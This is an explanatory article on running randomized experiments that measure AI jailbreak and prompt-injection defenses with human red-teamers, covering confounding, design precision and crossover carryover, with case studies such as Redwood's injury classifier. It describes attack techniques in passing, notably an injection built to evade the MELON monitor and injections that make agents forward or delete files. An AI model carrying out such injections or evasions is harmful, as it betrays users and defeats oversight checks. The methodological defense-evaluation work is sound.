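# Controlled Experiments That Compare AI Defenses Using Human Red-Teamers

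## Why measuring a defense needs a comparison group

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to behave in certain ways, such as refusing requests for help building a weapon. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models.

People get past these limits in two main ways. A jailbreak is a message from the user that gets the model to produce what its developer meant it to withhold, for instance by presenting the request as research for a spy thriller. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them, for example by forwarding or deleting private files. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) traces both to one weakness. A model receives its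 developer's commands and everyone else's text in the same form, and nothing in its design strictly separates the two.

A defense is anything a developer adds to a model to make attacks fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sorts defenses into four kinds. A developer can add warnings to the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. The developer can also train the model further on examples of attacks. A third option is a filter, usually a second model that reads messages or replies and blocks the suspicious ones. The fourth and rarest kind relies on a secret, such as a hidden test phrase that the model will fail to repeat if someone has hijacked it.

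To test a defense, developers hire or invite red-teamers, people who look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with its owner's consent. Red-teaming usually produces a list of attacks that worked. In a small number of studies, researchers run it as an experiment. They randomly assign attackers to models with different defenses, or with none, and compare the results. Each condition is called an arm of the experiment.

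### The effect of a defense

The effect of a defense is the difference between what a group of attackers would achieve against the defended model and what the same attackers would achieve against the undefended model, which is the same model without the defense. Let Y be 1 if an attacker succeeds within the time allowed and 0 if not. Every attacker then has two possible outcomes, Y(defended) and Y(undefended), and the effect is the average difference between them:

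E[Y(defended) − Y(undefended)]

E stands for the average over all attackers of interest. A value of −0.30 means the defense lowers the share of attackers who succeed by 30 percentage points. Y can also stand for another outcome, such as the number of forbidden answers an attacker extracts.

The notation follows Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which here is one person at one moment. Someone who attacks the defended model on Monday morning cannot also attack the undefended one that morning with exactly the same knowledge. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it.

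One way to measure a defense's effect is to test the same unit twice, once with the defense and once without it. This works for a light switch because the response doesn't depend on when the test happens and the first test doesn't affect the second. The second condition is hard to defend for a red-teamer who has just spent ten hours on one model and learned from it. The other way is to estimate the average effect across people instead of the effect on each person. Because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, we can estimate E[Y(defended)] from one group of people and E[Y(undefended)] from another, called the comparison group.

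### Two successes in a hundred

Suppose a developer adds a filter to a model and pays 100 people to attack it for ten hours each. Two succeed, so the attack success rate per person is 2 percent.

The 2 percent figure is only E[Y(defended)], so it is compatible with the filter having a large effect or almost none. If 60 of the 100 would have broken the undefended model, the filter's effect is −58 percentage points. If three would have, the effect is only −1 point.

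Factors other than the filter could keep the number low. The attackers may be weak. Nasr and colleagues ran an open contest with more than 500 participants and note that people in such events range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, and that the inexperienced may submit most of the attacks. The targets may be hard. A complete and correct laboratory procedure is harder to extract than a rude poem, and the model may not know the procedure. The judge, whether a person or a program, may be strict and reject partial answers that a real criminal would find useful. The attackers may also make little effort, since people paid for ten hours do not always spend all ten trying.

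Finally, the base model may already refuse harmful requests. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) set aside two standard collections of harmful prompts because attacks from them succeeded only 0.7 and 2.2 percent of the time on undefended models. A defense that did nothing would have appeared to block about 99 and 98 percent of those attacks.

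A comparison arm with the same targets, judge, pay and hours controls for much of this, because a strict judge or a base model that is hard to jailbreak lowers the success rate in both arms. But if the targets are so hard that nobody succeeds in either arm, the difference is zero and the developer still does not know whether the filter would stop anyone.

### Who attacks which model

The people being compared also have to be similar. Otherwise the comparison can be confounded, meaning that a third factor influences both which condition a person ends up in and how well that person does. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people with more bookshelves have healthier gums, because money buys both books and dental care. In red-teaming, the third factor can be skill.

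In a larger version of the invented example, the developer tests a useless filter with 40 experts and 160 novices. Each expert has a 40 percent chance of breaking the model, with or without the filter, and the novices never break it. The developer gives the undefended model to 100 people recruited at a security conference and the defended model to 100 recruited through an online job board. If 35 of the experts are in the first group and 5 are in the second, the developer should expect about 14 successes without the filter and 2 with it, so the filter would appear to prevent six out of seven successes even though it does nothing.

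Holland gives a formula for the error. When a treatment has the same effect on everyone, the difference one observes between the groups equals

true effect + {E[Y(undefended)] among those who got the defended model − E[Y(undefended)] among those who got the undefended model}

The term in braces is the gap that would exist between the two groups if nobody faced a defense. Here the true effect is 0 and that term is 0.02 − 0.14 = −0.12, so the whole observed difference of −12 points comes from recruitment.

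Confounding can also make a defense look harmful. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded against one undefended model and 23.8 percent against the same model behind a filter called PromptGuard. Because the filter only blocks things, we think differences in who attacked, and how often, more likely explain the gap than the filter helping attackers. The paper describes no random assignment of participants to the two versions, and the contest paid for the shortest winning prompt, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting. In a human test of *CommandSans* (2025), a defense that strips instructions out of the text a model reads, attackers could switch the defense off, so they chose their own condition for each attempt.

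If a computer assigns attackers to models at random, their skill cannot influence which model they attack. In the invented example, each arm now gets 20 experts on average and can expect 8 successes, so the expected difference is zero, which is the right answer. Random assignment also balances, on average, traits that nobody thought to record, such as patience or fluency in a language the filter handles badly. This is why Pfister and colleagues randomized both the model each player faced and the order of several of the defenses in Gandalf, their online game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password.

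Randomization balances the arms only on average, so a small experiment can still end up with unbalanced arms. With 200 people, 40 of them experts, an arm will typically get between 17 and 23 experts, and a 35-to-5 split will almost never occur. With 20 people, 4 of them experts, all four land in the same arm in about 9 percent of draws. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) disputes the common claim that randomization makes the groups equal in everything except the treatment, and adds that randomization does not by itself deliver a precise estimate. Attacks also vary from run to run, even when a program carries them out. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared independent runs of one automated attack on the same undefended model. The lists of harmful requests that got through correlated at only 0.62, where 1 would mean identical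 lists.

Random assignment also doesn't prevent differences that arise later. More people may drop out of the arm where they keep failing. People learn as they go, so someone who attacks several models in turn attacks the last with more skill than the first. Effort can also differ between arms. A filter that returns the same flat refusal fifty times may bore a paid volunteer into stopping after three hours, when an attacker with more at stake would have continued. The study would then overestimate the filter's effectiveness.

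The calculation above assumes that one person's result does not depend on which model somebody else received. Bashir and colleagues call a breach of this assumption interference. For example, if a red-teamer in the undefended arm posts a trick in a group chat, people in the defended arm can use it and succeed more often than they would have alone. The defense then looks weaker than it is against attackers who work alone. Real attackers do trade methods, so whether this counts as an error depends on which attackers the developer is worried about.

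### Why old attacks cannot stand in for people

A common and much cheaper procedure uses a fixed list of known attack prompts. The developer sends each prompt to both the undefended and the defended model and counts the successes. This appears to solve Holland's problem, that a researcher can't observe the same unit both with and without a treatment. A model that keeps no memory between conversations is not affected by earlier tests, so the developer sees both outcomes for every prompt without random assignment.

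A fixed list of attacks gives an average over prompts, but the question was about people, who write something different after a refusal. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to the defense, while a replayed attack is one written earlier, usually against another system. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a fixed list measures whether a defense recognizes known injections. It contains no attack designed around the defense under test.

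One such attack targeted MELON, a defense for models that can use tools, such as an email account. MELON runs the model twice, once on the user's real request and once on a harmless request to summarize the same material. If the model takes the same action both times, the action must have come from the material rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues gave an automated attacker a description of this mechanism. The attacker soon wrote injections with a condition that nobody would have had a reason to include before MELON existed: carry out these steps, but ignore them if you are only summarizing. The second run then no longer repeated the injected action, and 95 percent of the attacks succeeded.

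The same paper covers twelve defenses. For most of them, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, largely using fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. Against MetaSecAlign, a defense that works by extra training, the success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent.

Bayoumi and colleagues measured the gap with and without a defense, which makes their numbers more useful here. Their attacker was a language model that had up to ten attempts at each harmful request. The defense wrapped the user's message in warnings and had the model check its own reply.

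| Attack on the Qwen2.5-7B model | Undefended | Defended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt from a fixed list | 34.0% | 9.7% | −24.3 points |
| Up to ten adaptive attempts | 74.3% | 45.0% | −29.3 points |

The defended model looks safe on the fixed list, where fewer than one request in ten gets through, but a persistent attacker succeeds with nearly half of them. The defense also looks better in relative terms on the fixed list, where it removes 71 percent of successes, compared with 39 percent under adaptive attack. In percentage points, though, its effect is slightly larger against the adaptive attacker. Because a fixed list measures the defense against a different attacker, it can overstate or understate the defense's effect, depending on the scale. On the other model in the study, the fixed list ranked two of the defenses in the wrong order.

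Much of the rise came from persistence alone. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the model's replies and knew only that its attempts had failed got 70 requests past the undefended model and 41 past the defended one. Replaying a single prompt doesn't measure the effect of either learning from replies or persistence.

How effective a defense appears depends on the attack used against it, even when every attack is adaptive. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that let through 3 percent of harmful requests under one automated attack and 19 percent under another, although the second had one-thirtieth of the first's search budget.

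Fixed lists of attacks have also become less useful over time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that safety training has largely stopped well-documented tricks, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a template, while adaptive attacks work far better. A developer who replays those tricks against a recent model is mostly sending prompts that the model already refuses without a defense.

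Automated attackers also adapt and cost less than people, but they can miss attacks that people find. Nasr and colleagues compared their human contestants with an automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each combination and the search had one run. Of the three people who tried all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

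## Assigning human attackers to defended and undefended models

Researchers who run an experiment with human attackers first have to choose the unit of assignment, which is what they randomly assign to a defended or undefended model. The unit can be a person, so that each red-teamer attacks the same model for the whole study. It can also be smaller, such as a working day, a session of an hour or two, or a single task like extracting the answer to one forbidden question.

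### What to randomize

Randomly assigning each person to one arm is the simplest option. Nobody attacks both models, so practice on the undefended model can't affect results on the defended one. But chance can leave the arms unequal in skill when the study is small, and small studies are the norm. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 human red-teaming exercises, and most of those whose size it classifies had fewer than 100 red-teamers.

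If the unit of assignment is smaller than a person, such as a day or a session, each person can work in both arms. When the unit is a day, a computer randomly picks which model a red-teamer attacks each day, and the red-teamer has a full day to learn that model's weaknesses. Assigning by session gives more random draws per person, but red-teamers will have tricks from the last session fresh in mind when the model changes. The order of sessions within the day also has to be random. If everyone attacked the undefended model in the morning and the defended one in the afternoon, tiredness would make the defense look more effective than it is.

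A finer unit still to randomize is the task. Suppose a study has 20 forbidden questions. For each red-teamer, a computer can randomly assign ten questions to the defended model and the other ten to the undefended one. Over many red-teamers, each question appears about equally often in both arms, so neither arm gets most of the hard questions, and nobody has to attack the same question twice. The drawback is that red-teamers constantly switch between models. If they find a phrasing that works on the undefended model for question 3, they will probably reuse it on question 4, whichever model answers it.

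The unit of randomization also has to be large enough to keep people who influence each other in the same arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that measure how access to AI changes what people can do. It recommends choosing the unit based on how participants affect one another, and proposes cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups together. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, warns that participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information about the task. It also notes that people in a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours. Similarly, someone in the defended arm of a red-teaming experiment could practice at home on a public version of the model that lacks the defense.

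Feffer and colleagues list five exercises in which people attacked in teams. Teammates who share their discoveries have to be assigned to the same arm, which leaves few units to assign. For example, twenty red-teamers in four teams of five are only four units. There are six ways to put two teams in each arm, so the two strongest teams have a one in three chance of landing in the same arm. An analysis that treats the twenty people, or their thousand attempts, as independent will make the result look far more precise than it is.

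### One model per attacker, or several

Each attacker faces one arm in a between-subject design and several arms in turn in a within-subject design. Assigning people to arms gives a between-subject design, while assigning days, sessions or tasks usually gives a within-subject one. A study can also mix the two. In the Gandalf game, each player was randomly assigned a model but faced several defenses.

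The choice greatly affects precision. Suppose the outcome is the logarithm of the time an attacker needs to succeed. Logarithms are useful because a defense is more likely to multiply attack times than to add the same number of minutes for everyone, and multiplying times by a constant factor adds a constant on a log scale. Let σ be the standard deviation of log time across attackers, and assume it is the same in both arms.

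In a between-subject design with n people per arm, each arm's average has variance σ²/n. The two groups are independent, so their variances add up, and the variance of the estimated effect is

2σ²/n

In a within-subject design, n people each face both arms, and the researchers take the difference between each person's two log times. The variance of one such difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's log time on one model and the same person's log time on the other. Averaging over n people gives

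2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

The square root of either variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Suppose σ = 0.8, so that someone one standard deviation slower than average needs about 2.2 times as long. Suppose also that ρ = 0.5, n = 20, and the experiment finds that the defense doubles attack time.

| Design | People | Sessions | Standard error (log time) | 95% interval around a measured doubling |
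|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-subject | 40 | 40 | 0.25 | 1.2 to 3.3 times |
| Within-subject | 20 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 0.18 | 1.4 to 2.8 times |

The within-subject design gives a more precise estimate with half the people, and a between-subject design would need 80 people to match it. Part of this reduction comes from testing each person twice. The rest comes from the correlation (ρ) between each person's two times, because subtracting one from the other cancels much of that person's general skill. With ρ = 0, 20 people who each face both models give the same standard error as 40 who face one each. With ρ = 0.8, the standard error for those 20 people falls to 0.11.

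The correlation is high when the same people do well against both models. A defense can lower it by changing which skills matter. For example, a filter that catches encoded text may stop a red-teamer who relies on encoding and barely slow down one who invents cover stories.

The formula for the within-subject design also assumes that attacking one model doesn't change how well a person attacks the next. In practice people learn, and this carryover can bias the comparison even when the order is random. A team with many interchangeable attackers may therefore prefer a between-subject design, but a dozen experts are rarely enough for one.

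### Redwood's experiment with injury filters

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment of this second kind at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and its models are tiny by current standards.

The system under attack took three sentences of fan fiction and added one more, which was not allowed to introduce an injury. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. One language model wrote candidate sentences. A second model, a classifier, scored how likely each candidate was to contain an injury, and the system threw out any that scored above a threshold. To succeed, an attacker had to write a passage that introduced an injury but scored below the threshold. Attackers wrote and edited the text themselves, so they tested the classifier directly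 and did not have to get the first model to write an injury.

The defense was adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks that fooled earlier versions of it. The researchers compared four classifiers. They trained the baseline only on ordinary fan fiction with computer-written endings, and each of the others on the previous classifier's data plus one more batch of attacks.

| Classifier | Attacks added | Harmless sentences rejected | Injuries missed in ordinary text |
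|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 25.5% | 2 of 2,447 |
| + manual | 1,492 written by people | 27.0% | 3 of 2,447 |
| + paraphrases | 12,514 reworded by GPT-3 | 27.8% | 2 of 2,447 |
| + tool-assisted | 4,904 written by people with an attack tool | 24.5% | 2 of 2,447 |

The baseline, which serves as the undefended model here, was already a filter, so the experiment measured the effect of adversarial training but not of the filter itself. Because the batches accumulate, the experiment also can't show, for example, what the paraphrases would have achieved without the manual attacks.

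Two precautions kept other differences between the classifiers small. The researchers trained every classifier on 166,210 examples, removing one ordinary example for each attack they added, so a later classifier could not do better just because it had more training data. They also set each of the four thresholds to the strictest value that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged. Otherwise, a classifier could look robust simply by rejecting nearly everything. As the table shows, the fully trained classifier rejected slightly fewer harmless sentences than the baseline, so greater strictness doesn't explain its advantage.

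The attackers were paid contractors. The researchers put the four classifiers in a random order for each contractor and assigned a different one each day. They collected 14 days of data, enough for every contractor to spend at least three days on each classifier. This is a within-subject design with the day as the unit of assignment.

Contractors started from a passage that already contained an injury and edited it until its score fell below the threshold. The attack tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking a word brought up replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. In one attack that the paper records step by step, a contractor lowered the score of a sentence about searching through a hundred bodies from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes, mostly by using suggested replacements. Two other contractors then checked whether each submitted passage contained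 an injury, and a third settled disagreements.

Contractors clocked in before they began work, and the system clocked them out when they closed the page or after five minutes without activity. They did not know which classifier they were attacking. The real thresholds ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0021, but the researchers rescaled the displayed scores so that the target always appeared as 0.05.

### Why Redwood equalized time

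The schedule gave each classifier about the same number of attack hours. The researchers decided against collecting the same number of successful attacks on each classifier and comparing how long that took, because different contractors might be good at attacking different classifiers, which could bias the measurement.

An invented example shows how a quota can mislead even when two classifiers are equally hard to beat. Ann needs 10 minutes per success on either classifier, and Ben needs 30. The researchers want 60 successes on each. Ann starts on classifier A and Ben on classifier B. After 10 hours, Ann has finished A, while Ben has only 20 successes on B. Ann joins Ben, and together they get the remaining 40 in 5 hours. Classifier A took 10 person-hours, or 10 minutes per success, and classifier B took 20 person-hours, or 20 minutes per success. Classifier B looks twice as robust only because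 Ben worked 15 of the 20 person-hours spent on it.

If Ann and Ben each spend six hours on each classifier, they get 48 successes on each, an average of 15 minutes per success. When each attacker spends the same amount of time in every arm, the mix of attackers stays the same across arms, however fast each person works.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, another advantage of assigning whole days was that contractors could learn tricks that worked against one particular classifier. If the classifier had changed with every passage, contractors would probably have relied on general tricks, and a classifier with one unusual weakness would have looked safer than it was.

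*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's jailbreak filters, partly through human red-teaming without a fixed schedule. The amount of red-teaming differed between versions, and the paper cautions that several of its measures depend heavily on that amount. It also reports the average number of hours it took to find a serious vulnerability, which corrects for the amount of red-teaming on each version but not for differences in who did it.

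Even the amount of work is hard to measure without timing the attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimated the number of red-teaming queries by counting only queries from users who were refused more than 5 percent of the time, to exclude people using the program for other purposes. This makes the estimate depend on the defense, because a version that refused fewer queries would drop more users from the count even if they were trying just as hard. Redwood timed its contractors the same way whichever classifier they were attacking.

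### What Redwood found

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed for each success. The table gives average minutes per success, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Attack | Baseline classifier | Fully trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the attack tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the attack tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

With the tool, each classifier took longer to beat than the one before. Without it, in a smaller experiment, the time rose by a factor of 2.2 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 3.5). Ziegler and colleagues do not describe how they assigned contractors there, so the smaller experiment is weaker evidence than the main one. They also do not give the number of attackers in either experiment.

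*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating such results that includes the population, the comparison and the period. For Redwood's main experiment, the statement would be roughly that, among paid contractors using a word-replacement tool, assignment to the fully trained classifier rather than the baseline raised the average time per success from 13 to 26 minutes over 14 days of data collection. Claims about other attackers or other kinds of filter need further evidence.

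The researchers found no difference between the classifiers on ordinary text. They collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and every classifier missed two or three of these. They estimated that about 3 in 100,000 sentences that got past the baseline would contain an injury, compared with about 2 in 100,000 for the fully trained classifier. With so few misses, random testing would have needed a far larger sample to tell the classifiers apart, while paid attackers showed a clear difference within weeks.

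### Whether a success meant the same thing in each arm

Minutes per success can be compared across classifiers only if a success against one is about as bad as a success against another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes this point about attack success rates in general. It treats each rate as an estimate that depends on which attacks the attackers could have made and on what counts as success, so comparing two rates is meaningful only if both match.

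In Redwood's experiment, the injuries in successful attacks tended to be rated somewhat less serious and explicit when the classifier had more adversarial training. One researcher rated ten passages per classifier without knowing which classifier each passage had beaten. In the worst passage that beat the baseline, a character turns out to have lost a hand, while the worst one that beat the fully trained classifier only implies, in its last sentence, that the character's father had died earlier.

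A miscommunication with the company that supplied the labels made the problem worse. The people checking the test passages had to choose yes or no because they could not answer "Unsure," and they labeled many borderline passages as injuries. If borderline passages were more common against the fully trained classifier, as the ratings suggest, then the 26 minutes partly measure the time needed to produce a doubtful success. Finding an injury as clear as those in the baseline arm would have taken these contractors longer, so the doubling may understate how much the training helped against them.

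Stronger attackers could do much more than the contractors did. In about an hour with the same tool, one of the researchers got the filter to accept a passage in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. Ziegler and colleagues say the researchers and contractors used different methods to look for attacks. Random assignment made the comparison between classifiers fair for the people in the experiment, but the experiment did not measure what better attackers would have found.

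### What Redwood later withdrew

Redwood later said that its original announcement had been too positive given the weak results, and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. The project had aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random text or eliminated the most blatant failures. After the paper came out, a team member needed only about 40 minutes to find another passage with an explicit and instant death. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury, which was below the threshold.

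The team did not withdraw the measured times, but it suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognize telltale signs of its contractors' attacks. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly. A classifier could learn to flag passages that used such a tactic without getting any better at recognizing injuries elsewhere.

The experiment could not rule this out, because it tested the classifiers only on kinds of attack they had been trained on. The fully trained classifier was trained on thousands of attacks written with the tool and more than a thousand written without it, so its advantage in both rows of the table could come from training on the same kinds of attack. To test this, Redwood would have needed another group of attackers, with a different tool or different instructions, randomly assigned to the same classifiers.

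The instructions probably mattered a good deal. Redwood asked contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the injury, and later concluded that this led them toward borderline cases. Paying contractors for the most blatant injuries might have produced different attacks, and perhaps a different ratio between the classifiers.

Feffer and colleagues directly tested the influence of instructions, but used an AI attacker instead of people. They took instructions from five real human red-teaming exercises and rewrote them into 45 versions. The same attacker followed each version against the same five models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Instructions that contained examples were associated with higher attack success rates, and instructions that defined the harm explicitly were associated with lower ones. The five original texts differed in several ways at once, so the experiment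 doesn't establish that examples or definitions alone caused these differences. It still suggests that researchers should give both arms identical instructions and publish them with the results.

### Letting attackers choose

Some recent tests have let people attack both a defended and an undefended system without assigning them to either. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense that turns untrusted text, such as an email, into a picture before the model reads it. Models can read the picture, but they are less likely to obey instructions in it. Seven experts spent 144 hours trying to make AI agents carry out harmful actions in a simulated bank, and they chose whether to test each attack as text or as a picture.

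The experts submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 of these worked against at least one model in at least one format. The researchers then ran all 386 in both formats on 42 combinations of a user's request and an attacker's goal. They counted a combination as broken if any strategy succeeded on it.

| Model | Combinations broken, text | Combinations broken, picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 7.1% |
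| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

This design compares attacks rather than people. Both arms contain exactly the same attacks, so attacker skill doesn't differ between them. For the last two models, the difference is one combination out of 42.

The weakness is in how the experts produced the attacks. If they spent most of their time on the text version, the collection contains many attacks suited to text and few suited to pictures, and the defense looks better than it would against people who had worked on pictures for just as long. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the experts divided their time between the formats. They did include strategies that worked only as pictures, which makes this a harder test than replaying attacks written only against undefended models. A schedule like Redwood's, with a computer choosing the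 format each day, would have fixed the remaining problem.

The human test of *CommandSans*, in which attackers could switch the defense off, seems to have used a similar replay. The paper reports that 34.37 percent of attacks succeeded without the defense and 2.82 percent with it. An improved version, which the researchers trained after the test, let through 1.69 percent. These figures correspond to 122, 10 and 6 successes out of 355, which suggests that the researchers ran one set of attacks through all three versions. If so, the first two figures compare the same attacks with and without the defense, but they depend on how much effort people put into each setting. The third is weak evidence of how the improved version would fare against people, since nobody in the test could attack it and the researchers had trained it specifically to stop some of the successful attacks in that same set.

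## Learning and order effects when one person attacks several models

A red-teamer's performance changes as they attack several models in turn. After a few hours, they know the interface, what the judge accepts and how to phrase a request, which helps against any model. Fatigue reduces performance, because tired or bored people try fewer ideas. Carryover depends on which model they attacked earlier. For example, a morning spent attacking a filter may teach someone to split a request into harmless-looking pieces, whereas the undefended model may teach them only that almost any excuse works.

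Practice and fatigue depend on how long a person has worked, so researchers can cancel them out by varying the order of the models. Varying the order may not remove carryover from one model to the next.

### The two-period crossover

In a two-period crossover, a computer assigns half the attackers to face the undefended model first and the defended one second, and the other half to face them in the reverse order. Medical researchers often compare drugs this way. *Effect sizes and their variance for AB/BA crossover design studies* (Madeyski and Kitchenham, 2017) sets out the statistical model behind the design for software engineering experiments, and that model applies equally well to red-teaming.

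Let U and D be the average times that fresh attackers need against the undefended and defended models, and let s be the difference in minutes between one person's speed and the average. Practice and fatigue change everyone's time by p from the first period to the second. The second-period time changes by a further c_U if the person attacked the undefended model first, or c_D if they attacked the defended model first.

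| Order | First period | Second period | Defended minus undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended first | s + U | s + D + p + c_U | (D − U) + p + c_U |
| Defended first | s + D | s + U + p + c_D | (D − U) − p − c_D |

Subtracting one of a person's times from the other removes s. The researchers then average the two entries in the last column. The period effect p has opposite signs in the two rows and cancels, which leaves

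(D − U) + (c_U − c_D)/2

The bias is half the difference between the two carryovers. If both orders teach people equally useful things, it is zero.

Suppose an attack takes 20 minutes against the undefended model and 40 against the defended one, so the true gap is 20 minutes. If everyone attacks the undefended model first and practice saves 10 minutes on the second attack, the defended model takes 30 minutes and the measured gap is 10. Randomizing the order recovers the true gap on average, as long as practice saves the same amount of time in either order.

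| Minutes saved in the second period | Undefended first | Defended first | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in either order | 20, then 30 (gap 10) | 40, then 10 (gap 30) | 20 |
| 5 after undefended, 15 after defended | 20, then 35 (gap 15) | 40, then 5 (gap 35) | 25 |
| 15 after undefended, 5 after defended | 20, then 25 (gap 5) | 40, then 15 (gap 25) | 15 |

In the second row, p + c_U is −5 and p + c_D is −15. The carryovers therefore differ by 10, and the estimate is 5 minutes too high. This could happen if the elaborate tricks people develop against a filter also work on the undefended model, while the crude tricks that are enough for the undefended model fail against the filter. The third row is just as plausible. An undefended model gives full answers, so attackers learn what they are looking for, but they may learn very little from a filter that returns flat refusals. Researchers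 usually can't know in advance which way the bias will go.

The two groups also have to count equally. If 12 people start with the undefended model and 8 with the defended one, pooling all 20 gaps in the first row gives 18 minutes, because the larger group has the smaller gap. Averaging within each group and then averaging the two results gives 20 minutes.

Even when the period effect cancels in the average, it still adds spread to the data. In the first row, people's gaps are 10 or 30 minutes depending on their order, and an analysis that ignores order treats this spread as noise. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that some researchers assumed the design alone handled such problems. In 26 experiments, the researchers neither analyzed nor mentioned practice and fatigue. Only two experiments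 included carryover as a term in the analysis, even though every paper in the review cited guidelines that explain how.

The scale of measurement can also create apparent carryover, because practice is more likely to save a share of the time than a fixed number of minutes. If an attack without practice takes 20 minutes on the undefended model and 40 on the defended one, and practice saves a quarter of the time on the second model, people who start with the undefended model take 20 and then 30 minutes. The others take 40 and then 15. The gaps are 10 and 25 minutes, which average 17.5 instead of the true 20. The ratios of defended to undefended time are 1.5 and 2.67, and averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 2, the true ratio.

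### What it costs to correct for carryover

A crossover contains some information about carryover. If we add each person's two times instead of subtracting them, the average total is higher by c_U − c_D among people who faced the undefended model first. In the second row of the example, the totals are 55 and 45 minutes. Subtracting half the difference, 5 minutes, from the estimate of 25 gives the correct 20.

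Madeyski and Kitchenham advise against this correction. A person's total includes 2s, so the correction brings back the differences in skill that the crossover had removed. It also makes every second-period time drop out, leaving the first-period difference, 40 − 20, as the estimate, so only one of each person's two sessions is used.

Analyzing only the first period removes carryover completely, but it turns the study into a small between-subject experiment. In the previous section's example of 20 attackers, the standard error doubles from 0.18 to 0.36. If the measured effect is a doubling of attack time, the 95 percent interval widens from 1.4–2.8 times to about 1.0–4.0 times, so the experiment can barely rule out a defense that has no effect.

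Simulated medical trials in *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* show a similar loss. When a person's results had a correlation of 0.7 and there was no real carryover, the analysis detected the treatment's effect in 65 percent of trials without a carryover term and in 15 percent with one. But when the simulated carryover was at its largest, leaving the term out made the estimated effect about a quarter too small.

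Testing for carryover first, and analyzing only the first period if the test finds some, works badly in small studies. Suppose carryover makes a true twofold slowdown look like a 2.7-fold one in the experiment with 20 attackers. Even with a lenient 10 percent threshold for significance, the test would detect the carryover only about a quarter of the time. Also, if chance puts the faster attackers in one group, the resulting difference in the groups' totals may be mistaken for carryover. The researchers would then switch to a first-period comparison distorted by the same imbalance.

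Madeyski and Kitchenham recommend a crossover only when strong theory or a large earlier study suggests that carryover is negligible, and preferably when the correlation between a person's results exceeds 0.25. Few red teams will have such a study, but they can at least publish the first-period comparison next to the full one so readers can see whether the two disagree badly.

### Why a washout does not work for knowledge

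Drug trials usually deal with carryover by scheduling a washout period between treatments, long enough for the first drug to leave the body. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, researchers should consider a crossover only when the patient's condition is likely to stay stable and the treatment's effect disappears soon after treatment stops. Red-teaming meets neither condition, because red-teamers' skill improves during the study, and someone who has found that a filter misses requests written as poems will still know it a week later.

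Carryover in a drug trial can also be one-sided. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives the example of a drug whose effect lasts into the placebo period, while a placebo taken first is unlikely to affect the drug period. People learn from attacking an undefended model as well as a defended one, so an undefended model, unlike a placebo, can affect the period that follows.

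A break helps with fatigue and may blur the memory of an exact wording, but it also gives people time to think of new attacks or read about them. Frattini and colleagues found a washout in only three of their 67 experiments, and the two that gave its length used 30 minutes and a day. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) describes an experiment with a 30-minute washout. A washout is more likely to work for noise than for knowledge, because noise can be turned off. Even so, the researchers noted that the necessary length is usually not known beforehand, and they checked their data for carryover. Madeyski and Kitchenham argue that washouts hardly suit skills, since people are trained so that they keep what they learn.

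### Designs that reduce the problem

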